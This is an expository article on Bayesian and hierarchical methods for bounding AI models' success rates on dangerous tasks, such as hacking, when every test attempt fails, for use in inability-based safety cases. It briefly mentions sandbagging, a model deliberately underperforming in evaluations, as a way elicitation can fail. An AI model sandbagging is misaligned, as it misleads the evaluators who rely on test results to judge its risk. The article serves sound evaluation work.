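# Bayesian and hierarchical pooling of evidence for upper bounds on AI capabilities

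## What an upper bound claims and what pooling changes

An upper bound on an AI capability is a limit on how often a model could succeed at a task. Evaluators need one most when a model has never succeeded in their tests. A model that fails all ten attempts to break into a test server may be unable to do it, or it may succeed one time in twenty and have failed all ten by chance. More attempts would help distinguish these cases, but solving a single task in complex settings often costs hundreds of US dollars, according to the announcement of *HiBayES*, a statistical toolkit from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

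So evaluators also use failures on other tasks, results from checkpoints (versions of the model saved earlier in training), results from related models, and the general trend of capabilities. They usually combine, or "pool", this evidence with Bayesian and hierarchical models. The pooled bound can be far tighter than one from ten attempts, but it is justified only if the tasks and models are similar enough, and a record with no successes contains little information about how similar they are.

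### How failed attempts support a safety case

The upper bound is used in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear and aviation engineers wrote safety cases long before AI developers did. One way to make the case for an AI model is an inability argument, which Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) describe in *Safety case template for frontier AI* as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". The argument therefore cannot rely on refusals, filters or monitoring. *Safety Cases* (2024) likewise requires the model to be too weak to be dangerous even if its developer published it openly and removed every restriction.

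Goemans and colleagues apply the argument to hacking. The top-level claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The next level consists of risk models, each of which specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, the AI helps a technical non-expert find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. Evaluators can't test such scenarios directly, so the bottom level consists of results from proxy tasks, here capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string hidden in a target system. If the model fails these exercises, that supports the top-level claim only if the exercises are good proxies for real attacks and the evaluators drew out the model's full ability, which the field calls elicitation. Elicitation can fall short because the evaluators did not try hard enough or because the model was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

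*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes how evaluators could, in principle, put numbers into this chain. They identify the capabilities that harm would require, write tasks to test them, estimate from each task's result the probability that the model can solve it, and combine those estimates into one probability for the capability as a whole. In practice, evaluators usually skip the explicit probabilities. An upper bound provides a number for a task on which every run failed, and pooling is one way to combine the numbers across tasks.

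Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative risk threshold because they thought connecting test results to a quantitative one would suggest a rigour that the field does not have, though they list attaching probabilities to individual claims as future work. Their concern about rigour is a reasonable objection to quantitative bounds if readers take a bound to be the probability of a catastrophe. The objection is much weaker for a bound on the success rate at a named task, which is all the mathematics below gives.

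One demonstration is enough to show that a model has a capability, but no number of failures is enough to show that it lacks one. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) therefore models dangerous-capability testing as a way to estimate a *lower* bound, the highest level of danger that any test has detected. An upper bound requires both the test record and a probability model that links failures to a rate.

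### The bound from failures alone

Let p be the success rate: the probability that one attempt at a given task, under a fixed test setup, succeeds. If attempts are independent and p stays the same throughout, the number of successes in n attempts follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of seeing none is

(1 − p)^n.

For p = 5% and n = 10 this comes to 60%, so ten straight failures are entirely ordinary for a model that succeeds one time in twenty. As p rises the record becomes harder to explain. The conventional cut-off is the rate at which it would occur only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives the exact 95% upper confidence bound for a zero-success record:

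1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Ten failures give 25.9%. (This is a one-sided bound. Software that reports two-sided 95% intervals allows only 2.5% for error on the upper side and returns 30.8% for the same ten failures.)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the formula is approximately 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised in medicine in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for samples above 30. At n = 10 the rule gives 30%, compared with the exact 25.9%; at n = 120 the two differ by less than 0.05 percentage points.

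These limits are often looser than people expect. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe 167 patients who receive a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging, none of whom has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. For AI tests, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that finding no harmful output in 520 prompts is consistent with a rate as high as 0.57%. The textbook error bar is calculated from the observed rate multiplied by its complement, so it has zero width when every attempt fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give this as one reason to abandon it on small test sets.

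The count n also needs care. In Kaur's example, an expert sends a model a hundred probes and adapts each one to the last reply. Together these probes are one trial, and a second trial would require the expert to start again with nothing carried over. Counting each probe as a trial would shrink the bound by a factor of about thirty without justification.

Kaur also points out that changing the elicitation procedure or scoring rule changes the success rate without changing the model, so every bound on that rate applies only to the setup the evaluators sampled. A better prompt, better tools or some fine-tuning might raise the rate, and failures under the old setup, however many, don't limit the size of the increase.

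### Confidence and credible bounds

The 95% in a confidence bound describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound. If an evaluator repeated the whole test many times and computed the bound each time, at most 5% of the bounds would fall below the true rate, whatever that rate is. The theory gives no probability that the true rate is under 25.9%, the bound from this one test, because it treats the true rate as a fixed number.

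An upper credible bound does come with such a probability, but it requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over p before the test. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the chance of the observed record, (1 − p)^n, and rescales the product so that it sums to one. The result is the posterior, and the 95% credible bound is the value of p with 95% of the posterior below it.

Under a uniform prior, every rate p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After ten failures, the posterior is a Beta(1, 11) distribution, with density 11(1 − p)^10. The probability that p exceeds some value u is (1 − u)^11, and setting this to 0.05 gives u = 1 − 0.05^(1/11), or 23.8%. This is the same as the confidence bound for eleven failures instead of ten.

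The two numbers are close but mean different things, and Bowyer and colleagues note that people commonly misread confidence intervals as credible intervals. The statement "there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 23.8%" follows only if the evaluator thought beforehand that a success rate of 90% was as plausible as one of 1%. Few evaluators would think that of a task they chose for its difficulty, and a different prior, even one that statisticians also regard as neutral, can change the figure considerably.

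Bowyer and colleagues compared the methods by drawing 100 true success rates from the uniform distribution, simulating 200 test sets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counting how often each method's interval contained the true rate. The credible intervals reached their target coverage even on the smallest sets. This supports the method, but the simulated rates came from exactly the distribution that the prior assumed. A 95% credible bound is right 95% of the time on average over rates that follow its prior, whereas a 95% confidence bound is right at least 95% of the time at every rate, which usually makes it looser than necessary.

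### Twelve tasks with ten failures each

Suppose now that evaluators give a model 12 hacking tasks and 10 attempts at each, with the same prompt, tools and budget throughout. All 120 attempts fail. Ten is a realistic number of repeats. The *HiBayES* paper (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) used ten per task on a benchmark of multi-step assignments because heavier reasoning made each run expensive.

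The evaluators have to decide how closely related the tasks are. A case study for Stan, a programming language for statistical models, describes the options for repeated pass-or-fail trials. No pooling treats the tasks as unrelated and estimates each one separately. Each task then has ten failures and a 95% upper confidence bound of 25.9%. Complete pooling treats all tasks as having the same success rate, so the record counts as 120 failures at a single task and the bound drops to 1 − 0.05^(1/120), or 2.5%.

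The evaluators lowered the upper bound from 25.9% to 2.5% without running any new tests, by assuming that the model is equally likely to succeed at each of the twelve tasks.

Hardly anyone believes that literally of a real test suite, and partial pooling is the compromise. In a hierarchical model, the analyst assumes that the twelve rates come from a shared population distribution and estimates its spread from the data. In an example from Luettgau and colleagues, a low score on one reasoning benchmark informs the estimate for another. Each task's estimate moves toward the population average, and it moves further the more alike the tasks seem. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The tasks need not be identical, but the simplest models require them to be exchangeable, meaning that the analyst judges them alike before seeing any results, and relabelling them would leave the prior unchanged.

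When the data include both successes and failures, the differences between tasks show how much to pool. Twelve tasks with no successes provide very little of this information, because tasks with true success rates of zero, 0.1% and 5% would all produce ten failures in ten attempts more often than not. The amount of shrinkage therefore depends heavily on the hyperprior, the prior on the parameters of the population distribution.

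### Which rate the bound covers

"The success rate is below 2.5%" is ambiguous when there are twelve tasks. It may refer to the rate on one particular tested task, the average rate over the twelve, the highest rate among them, or the rate on an untested thirteenth task. An attacker cares about the tasks the model is good at, and the average can be low even when the suite includes one of them. The table gives 95% bounds on each of these rates from the same 120 failures. The credible bounds use a separate uniform prior for each task.

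| Rate | Confidence bound, tasks may differ | Credible bound, no pooling | Confidence bound, one common rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one tested task | 25.9% | 23.8% | 2.5% |
| Average over the 12 tasks | 2.5% | about 12% | 2.5% |
| Highest among the 12 tasks | 25.9% | 39.1% | 2.5% |
| On a new task | no limit | 95% | 2.5%, if it shares the rate |

The 2.5% bound on the average success rate holds without assuming that the tasks are alike. For a given average, 120 failures are most likely when all twelve rates are equal, so if the average is above 2.5%, the chance of 120 failures is below 5% however the rates are distributed. Assuming a common rate extends the bound from the average to each task, but the bound for an individual task can be wrong if the rates differ. A model that succeeds one time in five at one task and never at the other eleven has an average rate of 1.7%, and it would still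 fail all 120 attempts 11% of the time.

For the highest rate, the confidence bound stays at 25.9% because the task with that rate, whichever it is, also had ten failures in ten attempts. The credible bound is looser, at 39.1%, because the twelve rates are separately uncertain and any one of them could be high. Statisticians have studied maxima of this kind as a separate problem. For example, *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) concerns the largest probability among categories that have not yet appeared in a sample. Simple arithmetic on the single-task bounds does not give the other bounds. Averaging the twelve bounds of 25.9% gives 25.9% for the average rate, ten times the figure that the full record supports. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns more generally that combining rule-of-three bounds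 compounds their pessimism beyond the nominal 5%.

The new task is the hardest case. Kaur shows that a clean result on one distribution of prompts does not limit the harm rate under another without a further assumption linking the two, because all the harm might sit in a region that the test almost never samples. Random selection would provide such a link. If the twelve tasks were a random draw from a larger population, the upper bound on the chance of success in a single attempt at a newly drawn task would be 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or 22.1%. The exponent uses the 12 tasks rather than the 120 attempts because the model could solve about a fifth of the population every time and the draw could have missed that fifth. Lowering this bound would therefore require more tasks, rather than more attempts at the same twelve.

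However, evaluators rarely draw tasks at random. They write new tasks or choose existing ones. Goemans and colleagues note, as one weakness of their own template, that commercial pressure to deploy may give evaluators an incentive to choose tasks on which the system does badly.

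## Choosing a prior when there are no successes

The credible bound of 23.8% for one task with ten failures depends on the uniform prior. Statisticians have proposed several other priors for analysts who know little about a rate. When there are many successes and failures, these priors give nearly the same answer. After ten failures and no successes, their bounds range from 23.8% down to almost zero.

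### How the prior enters the bound

The usual priors for a success rate are beta distributions. A Beta(a, b) prior has a density proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1),

with a and b above zero and a mean of a/(a + b). Analysts often think of a as successes and b as failures that they treat as already seen. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^n, the chance of n failures, gives

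p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b + n − 1),

which is the shape of a Beta(a, b + n) distribution. The failures increase b and leave a as it was.

When all the plausible rates are small, the second factor is close to e^(−(n + b)p). Write t for (n + b)p. The posterior density of t is then proportional to t^(a − 1) × e^(−t), a gamma distribution in which neither n nor b appears. Its 95% point is a constant c(a) that depends only on a, so the 95% credible bound on the success rate is approximately

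c(a) / (n + b).

The constant is 3.00 for a = 1, 1.92 for a = 1/2 and 1.47 for a = 1/3. More failures lower the bound, and once n is much larger than b, the value of b hardly matters. The choice of a continues to matter, since the bounds for a = 1 and a = 1/3 differ by a factor of about two whether there have been a thousand failures or a million.

With many successes, the choice of a would matter little, because s successes change a to a + s, and a large s far exceeds any reasonable a. More generally, *Inferring the success parameter p of a binomial model from small samples* states that the prior stops mattering when successes and failures both far outnumber the prior's parameters. A record with no successes never meets this condition, however many trials it includes.

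### Priors meant to express ignorance

The table gives 95% bounds under priors that statisticians have used or discussed as neutral, and under one more that is close to the last of them. The right-hand column shows how often a model whose true success rate was just above the ten-failure bound would fail all ten attempts, leading the evaluator to report a bound that was too low.

| Prior | Bound after 10 failures | Bound after 120 failures at one task | Chance of ten failures just above the 10-failure bound |
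|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 23.8% | 2.4% | 7% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 17.1% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Kerman's neutral prior, Beta(1/3, 1/3) | 13.7% | 1.2% | 23% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.01) | 0.035% | 0.003% | over 99% |
| Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | none | none | – |

Harold Jeffreys derived his prior from a rule that gives equivalent results whether the analyst works with the rate or, say, its log-odds. The density is U-shaped, with peaks at 0 and 1. As Winkler, Smith and Fryback explain, a run of failures removes the peak at 1 and leaves a posterior concentrated near zero. The smaller a is, the more of the prior lies near 0 and 1, and the lower the upper bound.

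Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, proposed a = 1/3 because it puts the posterior median almost exactly at the observed rate. If one attempt in 40 succeeds, the posterior probability that the true rate exceeds 1/40 is 51%, compared with 73% under the uniform prior. This property holds only when the record contains at least one success and one failure, so it does not justify a = 1/3 when there are no successes. In that case, Kerman says, the likelihood provides no evidence that the rate differs from zero, so any such evidence must come from the prior. He derives a "rule of three halves" from his prior, about 1.5/n, but considers such figures essentially arbitrary unless the analyst regards the prior as informative.

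The Haldane prior, Beta(0, 0), has a density proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. Multiplying it by the likelihood of n failures gives (1 − p)^(n − 1)/p. The area under this curve near zero is infinite, so it can't be normalized into a posterior and gives no bound. Using Beta(a, a) with a tiny positive a avoids the infinity but creates another problem. *Approximation of improper priors* (2013) notes that Beta(a, a) has two different limits as a shrinks to zero. One is the Haldane prior, and the other puts half the probability on a rate of exactly zero and half on exactly one. With a prior close to the second limit, an analyst becomes almost certain of inability after a single failed attempt, even though the prior looked like an expression of ignorance.

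A two-sided interval can exclude a success rate of zero even when every attempt failed. For the uniform prior with no successes, *The Bayesian Way* (2025) derives an equal-tailed interval, which leaves out 2.5% of the posterior probability at each end. After ten failures, this interval runs from 0.23% to 28.5%.

### The case for the uniform prior

Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, defend the uniform prior. They show that among the common non-informative priors, only the uniform prior and one due to Zellner agree with the rule of three. According to Kerman, the same statisticians also showed by example that priors with a or b below 1 can affect the posterior too strongly. Tuyl (2017), in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, extends the defence to tests with more than two outcomes. He finds a newer "overall objective" prior inadequate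 when some outcomes have zero counts.

The right-hand column of the table supports them. An evaluator who uses the uniform prior reports too low a bound at most 7% of the time, close to the intended 5%, whereas with the Jeffreys prior this can happen 15% of the time. This favours the uniform prior for a safety case whose readers want guaranteed error rates, though they could use the confidence bound of 25.9% instead. Kerman objects that the uniform prior is cautious only because it puts so much weight on rates around one half. A symmetric prior with a > 1 would be even more cautious, but nobody proposes using one for the sake of caution.

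The uniform prior looks worse when used for prediction. With this prior, the chance that m further attempts all fail after n failures is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so after ten failures the evaluator should give a 48% probability to at least one success in the next ten attempts. Tuyl and colleagues examined such predictions because others had misread the rule of three as a limit of three events in a second experiment of the same size. The rule limits the expected number of events to three, but the actual number varies around the expected number. In large samples, the chance of more than k events in the second experiment is 1/2^(k + 1), which is 6.25% for k = 3 and 3.1% for k = 4, so they suggest a "Rule of Four" for predictions.

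The uniform prior implies nearly even odds that the model will solve the hacking task in the next ten attempts. Evaluators who chose the task because they thought it was beyond the model would be unlikely to bet on success at those odds, and if so, the uniform prior does not represent their beliefs.

### An informative prior for 167 patients

Winkler and colleagues conclude from such examples that analysts should use what is already known. In their contrast-agent case, the rule of three gave an upper bound of 1.8%, but doctors know that the old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. They take 0.15% as the prior mean for the new agent and judge it 95% likely that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%, five times the old risk. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits both statements. It carries as much weight as data from 28 patients with 0.042 reactions among them.

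After 167 patients with no events, the posterior is Beta(0.042, 194.96). Its mean is 0.022% and its 95% upper bound is 0.11%, a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure. Winkler and colleagues then keep the prior mean at 0.15% and vary the prior's weight from 1 patient to 5,000. The bound changes a good deal but never exceeds 0.4%.

This shows that the bound stays low if the prior mean is right, but not that two judgements are enough to determine the bound. Kerman used the same method to build a prior for a clinical study with 2 adverse events among 1,400 patients, and found a second beta distribution with the same mean and 95% point but more than five times the weight. The contrast-agent prior also has such an alternative, approximately Beta(0.224, 149). With the same 167 patients, it gives a bound of about 0.35%, three times the published one. A doctor who had stated only the mean and the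 95% point could not choose between the two bounds.

Suppose evaluators expect success rates of about 5% and adopt a Beta(1, 19) prior. After ten failures, the 95% upper bound is 9.8%, compared with 23.8% under a uniform prior. The Beta(1, 19) prior alone puts the bound at 14.6% before any attempt, and the ten failures lower it by about a third. Much of the low bound therefore comes from the expectation, which evaluators can show by reporting the bounds from before and after the test. The expectation might come from earlier models or a scaling trend, but either way it needs its own evidence.

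The article drew letters from Browne and Eddings, published in *Letters to the Editor*, who both wanted methods that work without a prior. Browne pointed out that an investigator who refuses to state a prior still needs an upper limit, and that 3/n is a poor approximation in small samples. The 3/n limit is 7.8% too high at n = 20 and at least 20% too high below n = 9. He proposed 3/(n + 1.7), which stays within about 1% of the exact limit from n = 3 upward. For ten attempts, it gives 25.6%, while the exact limit is 25.9%.

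However, he wrote the exact formula as 1 − 0.95^(1/n), which gives 0.5% for ten attempts. In their reply, Winkler and colleagues corrected the 0.95 to 0.05 and cited the slip as evidence for his point that few people know the formula. They added that everything they had said about the rule of three applied equally to his version. In their view, a small sample makes thinking about the prior "an obligation", because the data contribute so little.

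Browne's rule approximates the confidence bound well, so an evaluator who wants that bound can use either the rule or a calculator. The dispute is about whether the bound is enough for a deployment decision, which also requires some view of how likely the rates below it are.

### When a cautious input gives a less cautious conclusion

Choosing the highest defensible bound can go wrong, though evaluators may still prefer it because they see overstating a danger as the safer mistake. Newborn screening provides an example. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental blood-screening programme for genetic metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her parents wanted to know the probability that she had the disorder. That depends on p, here the rate of false positives among healthy babies, and the programme had seen no false positives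 before Casey's test.

The rule of three gives an upper bound on p of 3/13,000, or 0.023%. The disorder affects about 1 baby in 250,000, and the test detects 99.9% of cases. With p at this bound, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 1.7% that Casey has the disorder (the article prints 0.018). If p were equal to the observed rate of zero, the probability would be 100%. Using the "conservative" bound means assuming many false alarms, which makes a real illness look unlikely.

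After consulting medical experts, Winkler and colleagues assigned p a Beta(1, 999) prior. Updating on 13,000 negatives gives a Beta(1, 13,999) posterior. Its mean, 1/14,000, is the relevant number for a single test result. Using it gives a 5.3% probability of illness, about three times the figure from the upper bound. They conclude that analysts should report the whole distribution candidly and save caution for the decision.

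AI evaluators can make the same mistake. Suppose a model has failed a task ten times, and its successor solves the task on the first attempt. Before that attempt, the evaluators thought there was a 5% chance that the successor had gained the capability, in which case it would succeed half the time. If they use the old model's upper confidence bound of 25.9% as the success rate for an unimproved model, the success raises this probability only to 9%. If they use the posterior mean under the uniform prior, 1/12, the probability rises to 24%. Using the upper bound makes them less concerned about the new model because it treats success without improvement as more likely.

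### A lump of probability on exact inability

Every prior with a smooth density gives zero probability to p being exactly zero. An evaluator who uses one can never conclude that a model is unable to do a task, only that its success rate is low. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, trace this problem to Laplace, whose uniform prior gave general laws no chance of being true. Their example is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have verified it up to 4 × 10^18, but Laplace's analysis still gives it a probability of zero. Jeffreys objected that such results did not match his beliefs "or anybody else's".

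The remedy is to put a lump of prior probability on the law itself. In *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, Etz and Wagenmakers (2015) credit the idea to articles that Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys published from 1919 to 1923. They credit Haldane with a concrete version in 1932, which combined a lump with a continuous density. For a capability, half the prior goes on a success rate of exactly zero, and the other half is spread uniformly from 0 to 1.

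Inability predicts ten failures with probability 1. The uniform half predicts them with the average of (1 − p)^10, which is 1/11. The ten failures therefore favour inability by a factor of 11, and even odds become odds of 11 to 1, so the posterior probability of inability is 11/12. The remaining 1/12 follows the Beta(1, 11) distribution from before. For any u above zero, the probability that the rate exceeds u is

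(1/12) × (1 − u)^11.

Setting this probability to 0.05 gives (1 − u)^11 = 0.6 and a 95% upper bound of 4.5%, instead of 23.8%. The predicted chance of a success in the next ten attempts also falls, from 48% to 4%.

The drawback is that the bound now depends on the size of the lump. A lump of 10% gives a bound of 18.1%, and one of 25% gives 12.4%. With a lump of 64%, more than 95% of the posterior is at zero, so the "95% bound" is exactly zero. A lump of 50% also gives a bound of zero after 18 failures, even though a model with a 5% success rate would have a 40% chance of failing 18 times in a row. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) discusses a similar prior by Jeffreys, with lumps at both ends of the scale, and calls its construction ingenious but ad hoc.

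The result also depends on the other half of the prior, which describes how often a capable model succeeds. If that rate follows Beta(1, b), the general formula from Wagenmakers and colleagues gives a factor of 1 + n/b in favour of inability after n failures. With the Beta(1, 19) prior from above, ten failures favour inability by a factor of only 1.5 and raise its probability from 50% to 60%. The bound is then 6.9%, looser than the 4.5% under the uniform prior, even though Beta(1, 19) assumes that capable models succeed less often. The uniform prior gave a stronger result because it assumes that a capable model would probably have succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

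An evaluator can justify putting a lump of prior probability on a success rate of exactly zero when the setup makes failure certain. A model without network access can't download a file, and a fully patched server may have no hole to exploit. In most other setups, exact zero is hard to defend, because a language model chooses each token from a probability distribution that usually gives every token some chance, so a successful sequence of commands has a positive probability, however small. Jeffreys was thinking of scientific laws, and Augustus De Morgan, whom Wagenmakers and colleagues quote, based the high probability of a new law on the long experience that nature follows uniform laws. To set the lump on similar grounds, evaluators would need a record of how often a model that failed a task ten times went on to fail the next thousand attempts, and without one they are choosing a lump of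 one half by convention.

The lump is easier to defend if it means "too low to matter". At a rate of 0.1%, ten attempts all fail 99% of the time, so ten failures are almost as likely at that rate as at zero, and spreading the lump over rates below 0.1% would barely change the 4.5% bound. But someone has to decide which rates are too low to matter. An attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts at a rate of 0.1% has a 63% chance of at least one success.

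Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2024), who are committed defenders of the uniform prior, discuss the potential need for a lump when no events have occurred and propose their own way to include it in *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference*. If evaluators use a lump, "4.5%" is a poor summary of the result. It is clearer to report the size of the lump, an 8% probability that the model can do the task at all, and a 23.8% bound on its success rate if it can.

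With 12 tasks, the evaluators must also decide whether the tasks share one lump or each have their own. If each task has its own independent lump of one half, then after ten failures on each task there is a 65% chance that the model can do at least one of them. If the tasks share one lump, so that the model either can do none of them or has the same uniformly distributed success rate on all of them, that chance is less than 1%. The 120 failures are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the evaluators' assumption about how the tasks are related.

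### What the failures contribute on their own

A likelihood ratio measures the evidence in the test without using a prior over rates. It is the probability of the test record under one success rate divided by its probability under another. For n failures and candidate rates p₁ and p₂, the ratio is [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂)]^n. Multiplying the evaluator's prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds.

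Kaur applies this to 520 prompts that all produced harmless responses and compares a harm rate of 0.1% with one of 0.05%. The likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.77, so someone who thought the two equally likely would lower their probability for the higher rate from 50% to 44%. Halving the odds of the higher rate would take 1,386 harmless responses. If releasing an unsafe model were a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the odds would have to fall by a factor of 100, which would take 9,204 harmless responses.

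For the ten failed hacking attempts, the same formula also gives 0.77 when comparing rates of 5% and 2.5%. The two tests provide equal evidence because the ratio depends mainly on the number of attempts multiplied by the rates, and that product is about the same in both. Changing the odds between 5% and 2.5% by a factor of 100 would take 178 failures. But ten failures are strong evidence against high rates, since they are about 600 times as probable at a rate of 5% as at 50%. So under almost any prior, the data rule out a model that usually succeeds, but the relative probabilities of rates of a few percent still depend mainly on the prior.

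A single success can be stronger evidence than a clean record. In Kaur's example, one harmful response among the 520 would shift the odds toward the higher rate by a factor of 1.54, slightly more than the clean record shifts them toward the lower rate. When the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the clean record is the stronger evidence, because a tester would expect several harmful responses at those rates.

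Eddings, in his letter on the contrast-agent article, proposed reporting the likelihood directly. His support interval contains every rate that makes the record at least 1/k as probable as the best-fitting rate does. With no successes in n trials, the best-fitting rate is zero and the interval's upper end is 1 − k^(−1/n). For ten failures, the upper end is 18.8% with k = 8 and 29.3% with k = 32, two common choices. Setting k = 20 gives 25.9%, the same as the confidence bound. Winkler replied that experimenters should publish the likelihood, but should also commit to a prior and show how the results change under reasonable alternatives, since someone usually has to make a decision. Reporting both is the better practice because readers can then apply their own prior or look for bounds that hold across a set of priors.

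Likelihood ratios still require the evaluator to specify which success rates to compare. For a claim of inability, the evaluator needs the rate at which a capable model would succeed on the same test. Kaur recommends measuring this rate with a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the capability. If the reference model solves the task in 30% of attempts, an equally capable model would fail ten times in a row 3% of the time, so ten failures favour inability by a factor of 35. If the reference model succeeds in 5% of attempts, the factor is 1.7. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often the test elicits the capability from them. Even with a reported rate, the factor would overstate the evidence if the tested model was sandbagging and the reference model was not.

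## Bounds that hold for a whole set of priors

The credible bounds for ten failures at one task ran from 23.8% down to almost zero, and each required a complete prior, with a probability for every range of success rates. Few evaluators could defend such a prior in full. In conservative Bayesian inference, the evaluator states only what they can defend about the prior, for example "I am 90% confident that the rate is at most 1%", and reports the worst posterior among all the priors that fit this statement. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) credits the idea to a 2011 article by Bishop and colleagues. Engineers have since applied it to nuclear protection systems and autonomous vehicles, which must run for a very long time without a failure.

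A failure-free test of a reactor's software corresponds to a zero-success record for an AI model, because the dangerous event in that field is a software failure, while for AI capabilities it is a success by the model. "Confidence" in this literature means the posterior probability that a claim is true, which is different from the 95% in a confidence bound.

### The worst prior for a single statement

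Suppose the evaluator gives a prior probability θ to the success rate being at most e, and wants to claim that the rate is at most b, where e < b. (Here b is no longer a parameter of a beta prior.) After n failures, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each rate p by (1 − p)^n. The confidence in the claim is the resulting weight at or below b, divided by the total weight.

The worst prior makes that fraction as small as the statement allows. The share θ has to lie between 0 and e, and the failures support it least at e itself, where its weight is θ(1 − e)^n. The remaining share can lie anywhere above e. It counts against the claim only if it lies above b, and it keeps the most weight just above b, where the failures are easiest to explain. Its weight there is (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n, so the lowest possible confidence in the claim is

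θ(1 − e)^n / [θ(1 − e)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

With θ = 90%, e = 1% and b = 5%, ten failures raise the confidence from 90% to 93.1%, and twenty raise it to 95.4%. The evaluator starts with odds of 9 to 1 and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio between rates of 1% and 5%, which is 1.51 for ten failures.

Setting the confidence to 95% and solving for b gives a 95% upper credible bound that holds for every prior in the set:

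1 − (1 − e) × [θ / (19(1 − θ))]^(1/n).

The table uses e = 1%. The last row gives the ordinary confidence bound for comparison.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1% | Bound after 10 failures | Bound after 120 failures at one task | Failures needed to claim at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40.8% | 5.2% | 125 |
| 50% | 26.3% | 3.4% | 72 |
| 90% | 8.1% | 1.6% | 19 |
| None stated (confidence bound) | 25.9% | 2.5% | 59 |

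An evaluator whose prior confidence is below about 51% gets a looser bound from ten failures than the confidence bound, which uses no prior. The two results are consistent because the bounds mean different things.

The statement also sets a floor of e on the bound. No number of failures supports a lower claim, because the whole share θ might sit at e. In the contrast agent example from the previous section, Winkler and colleagues were 95% sure that the risk was below 0.75%, and their full prior gave a bound of 0.11% after 167 patients without a reaction. A doctor who defends only the 95% judgement still has a bound of 0.75% after the same data. To get a lower one, they would have to defend a second statement, such as a prior mean or a probability for some smaller risk.

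### Where the initial confidence comes from

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how far an autonomous vehicle would have to drive without a fatality to support 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. The human rate in the United States was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A widely cited RAND Corporation study had calculated 275 million miles using classical statistics. Zhao and colleagues set e at a hundredth of the human rate and found that the vehicle needs 69 million miles if θ = 90% and 476 million if θ = 10%.

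The initial confidence alone therefore changes the requirement by a factor of seven. Zhao and colleagues would start from the share of similar systems, among those that passed similar checks, that turned out to be that safe after long operation, and would reduce it somewhat in case the data are unreliable. Simulated driving and formal verification can add to this confidence. Verification is realistic when the vehicle has a simple backup system that brings it to a stop. An inability argument has no equivalent of that backup system, since it concerns what the model could do with every safeguard removed.

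AI evaluators would have to build the track record from other tasks. Suppose they collect tasks on which they were similarly confident before testing, and check each one with 299 attempts, all of which must fail to bring the 95% confidence bound down to 1%. If all eight tasks they check pass, a uniform prior on the share of such tasks that would pass gives a 9/10 probability that the next one will, which would justify θ = 90%. Building this record takes about 2,400 attempts, after which the new claim needs only 19 more. Evaluators could reuse the record for many later tests, but only if the new tasks resemble the old ones.

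A single success reduces the worst-case confidence in the claim to zero, because one prior that fits the statement puts the share θ at exactly zero, and a success rules that out. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by setting a lowest possible rate of 10^(−15) deaths per mile, on the grounds that a tyre can fail however good the software is. Even with this minimum, supporting a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death takes 3.9 billion miles in the worst case, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. It is hard to see what the corresponding minimum would be for a language model's success rate at hacking.

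### A different claim has a different worst prior

The two-point prior above is the worst case for the claim "at most 5%", but not for other claims. Suppose the evaluator with θ = 90% and e = 1% wants to predict the next ten attempts. The chance of at least one success is now highest, at 11.9%, when the remaining 10% of the prior is placed at a rate of about 7.9%. Lower rates make a success in the next ten attempts less likely, and higher rates fit the past ten failures less well. Reusing the earlier prior gives a slightly low 11.7%. Zhao and colleagues warn that this kind of reuse always gives an optimistic answer, and the error can be larger than it is here.

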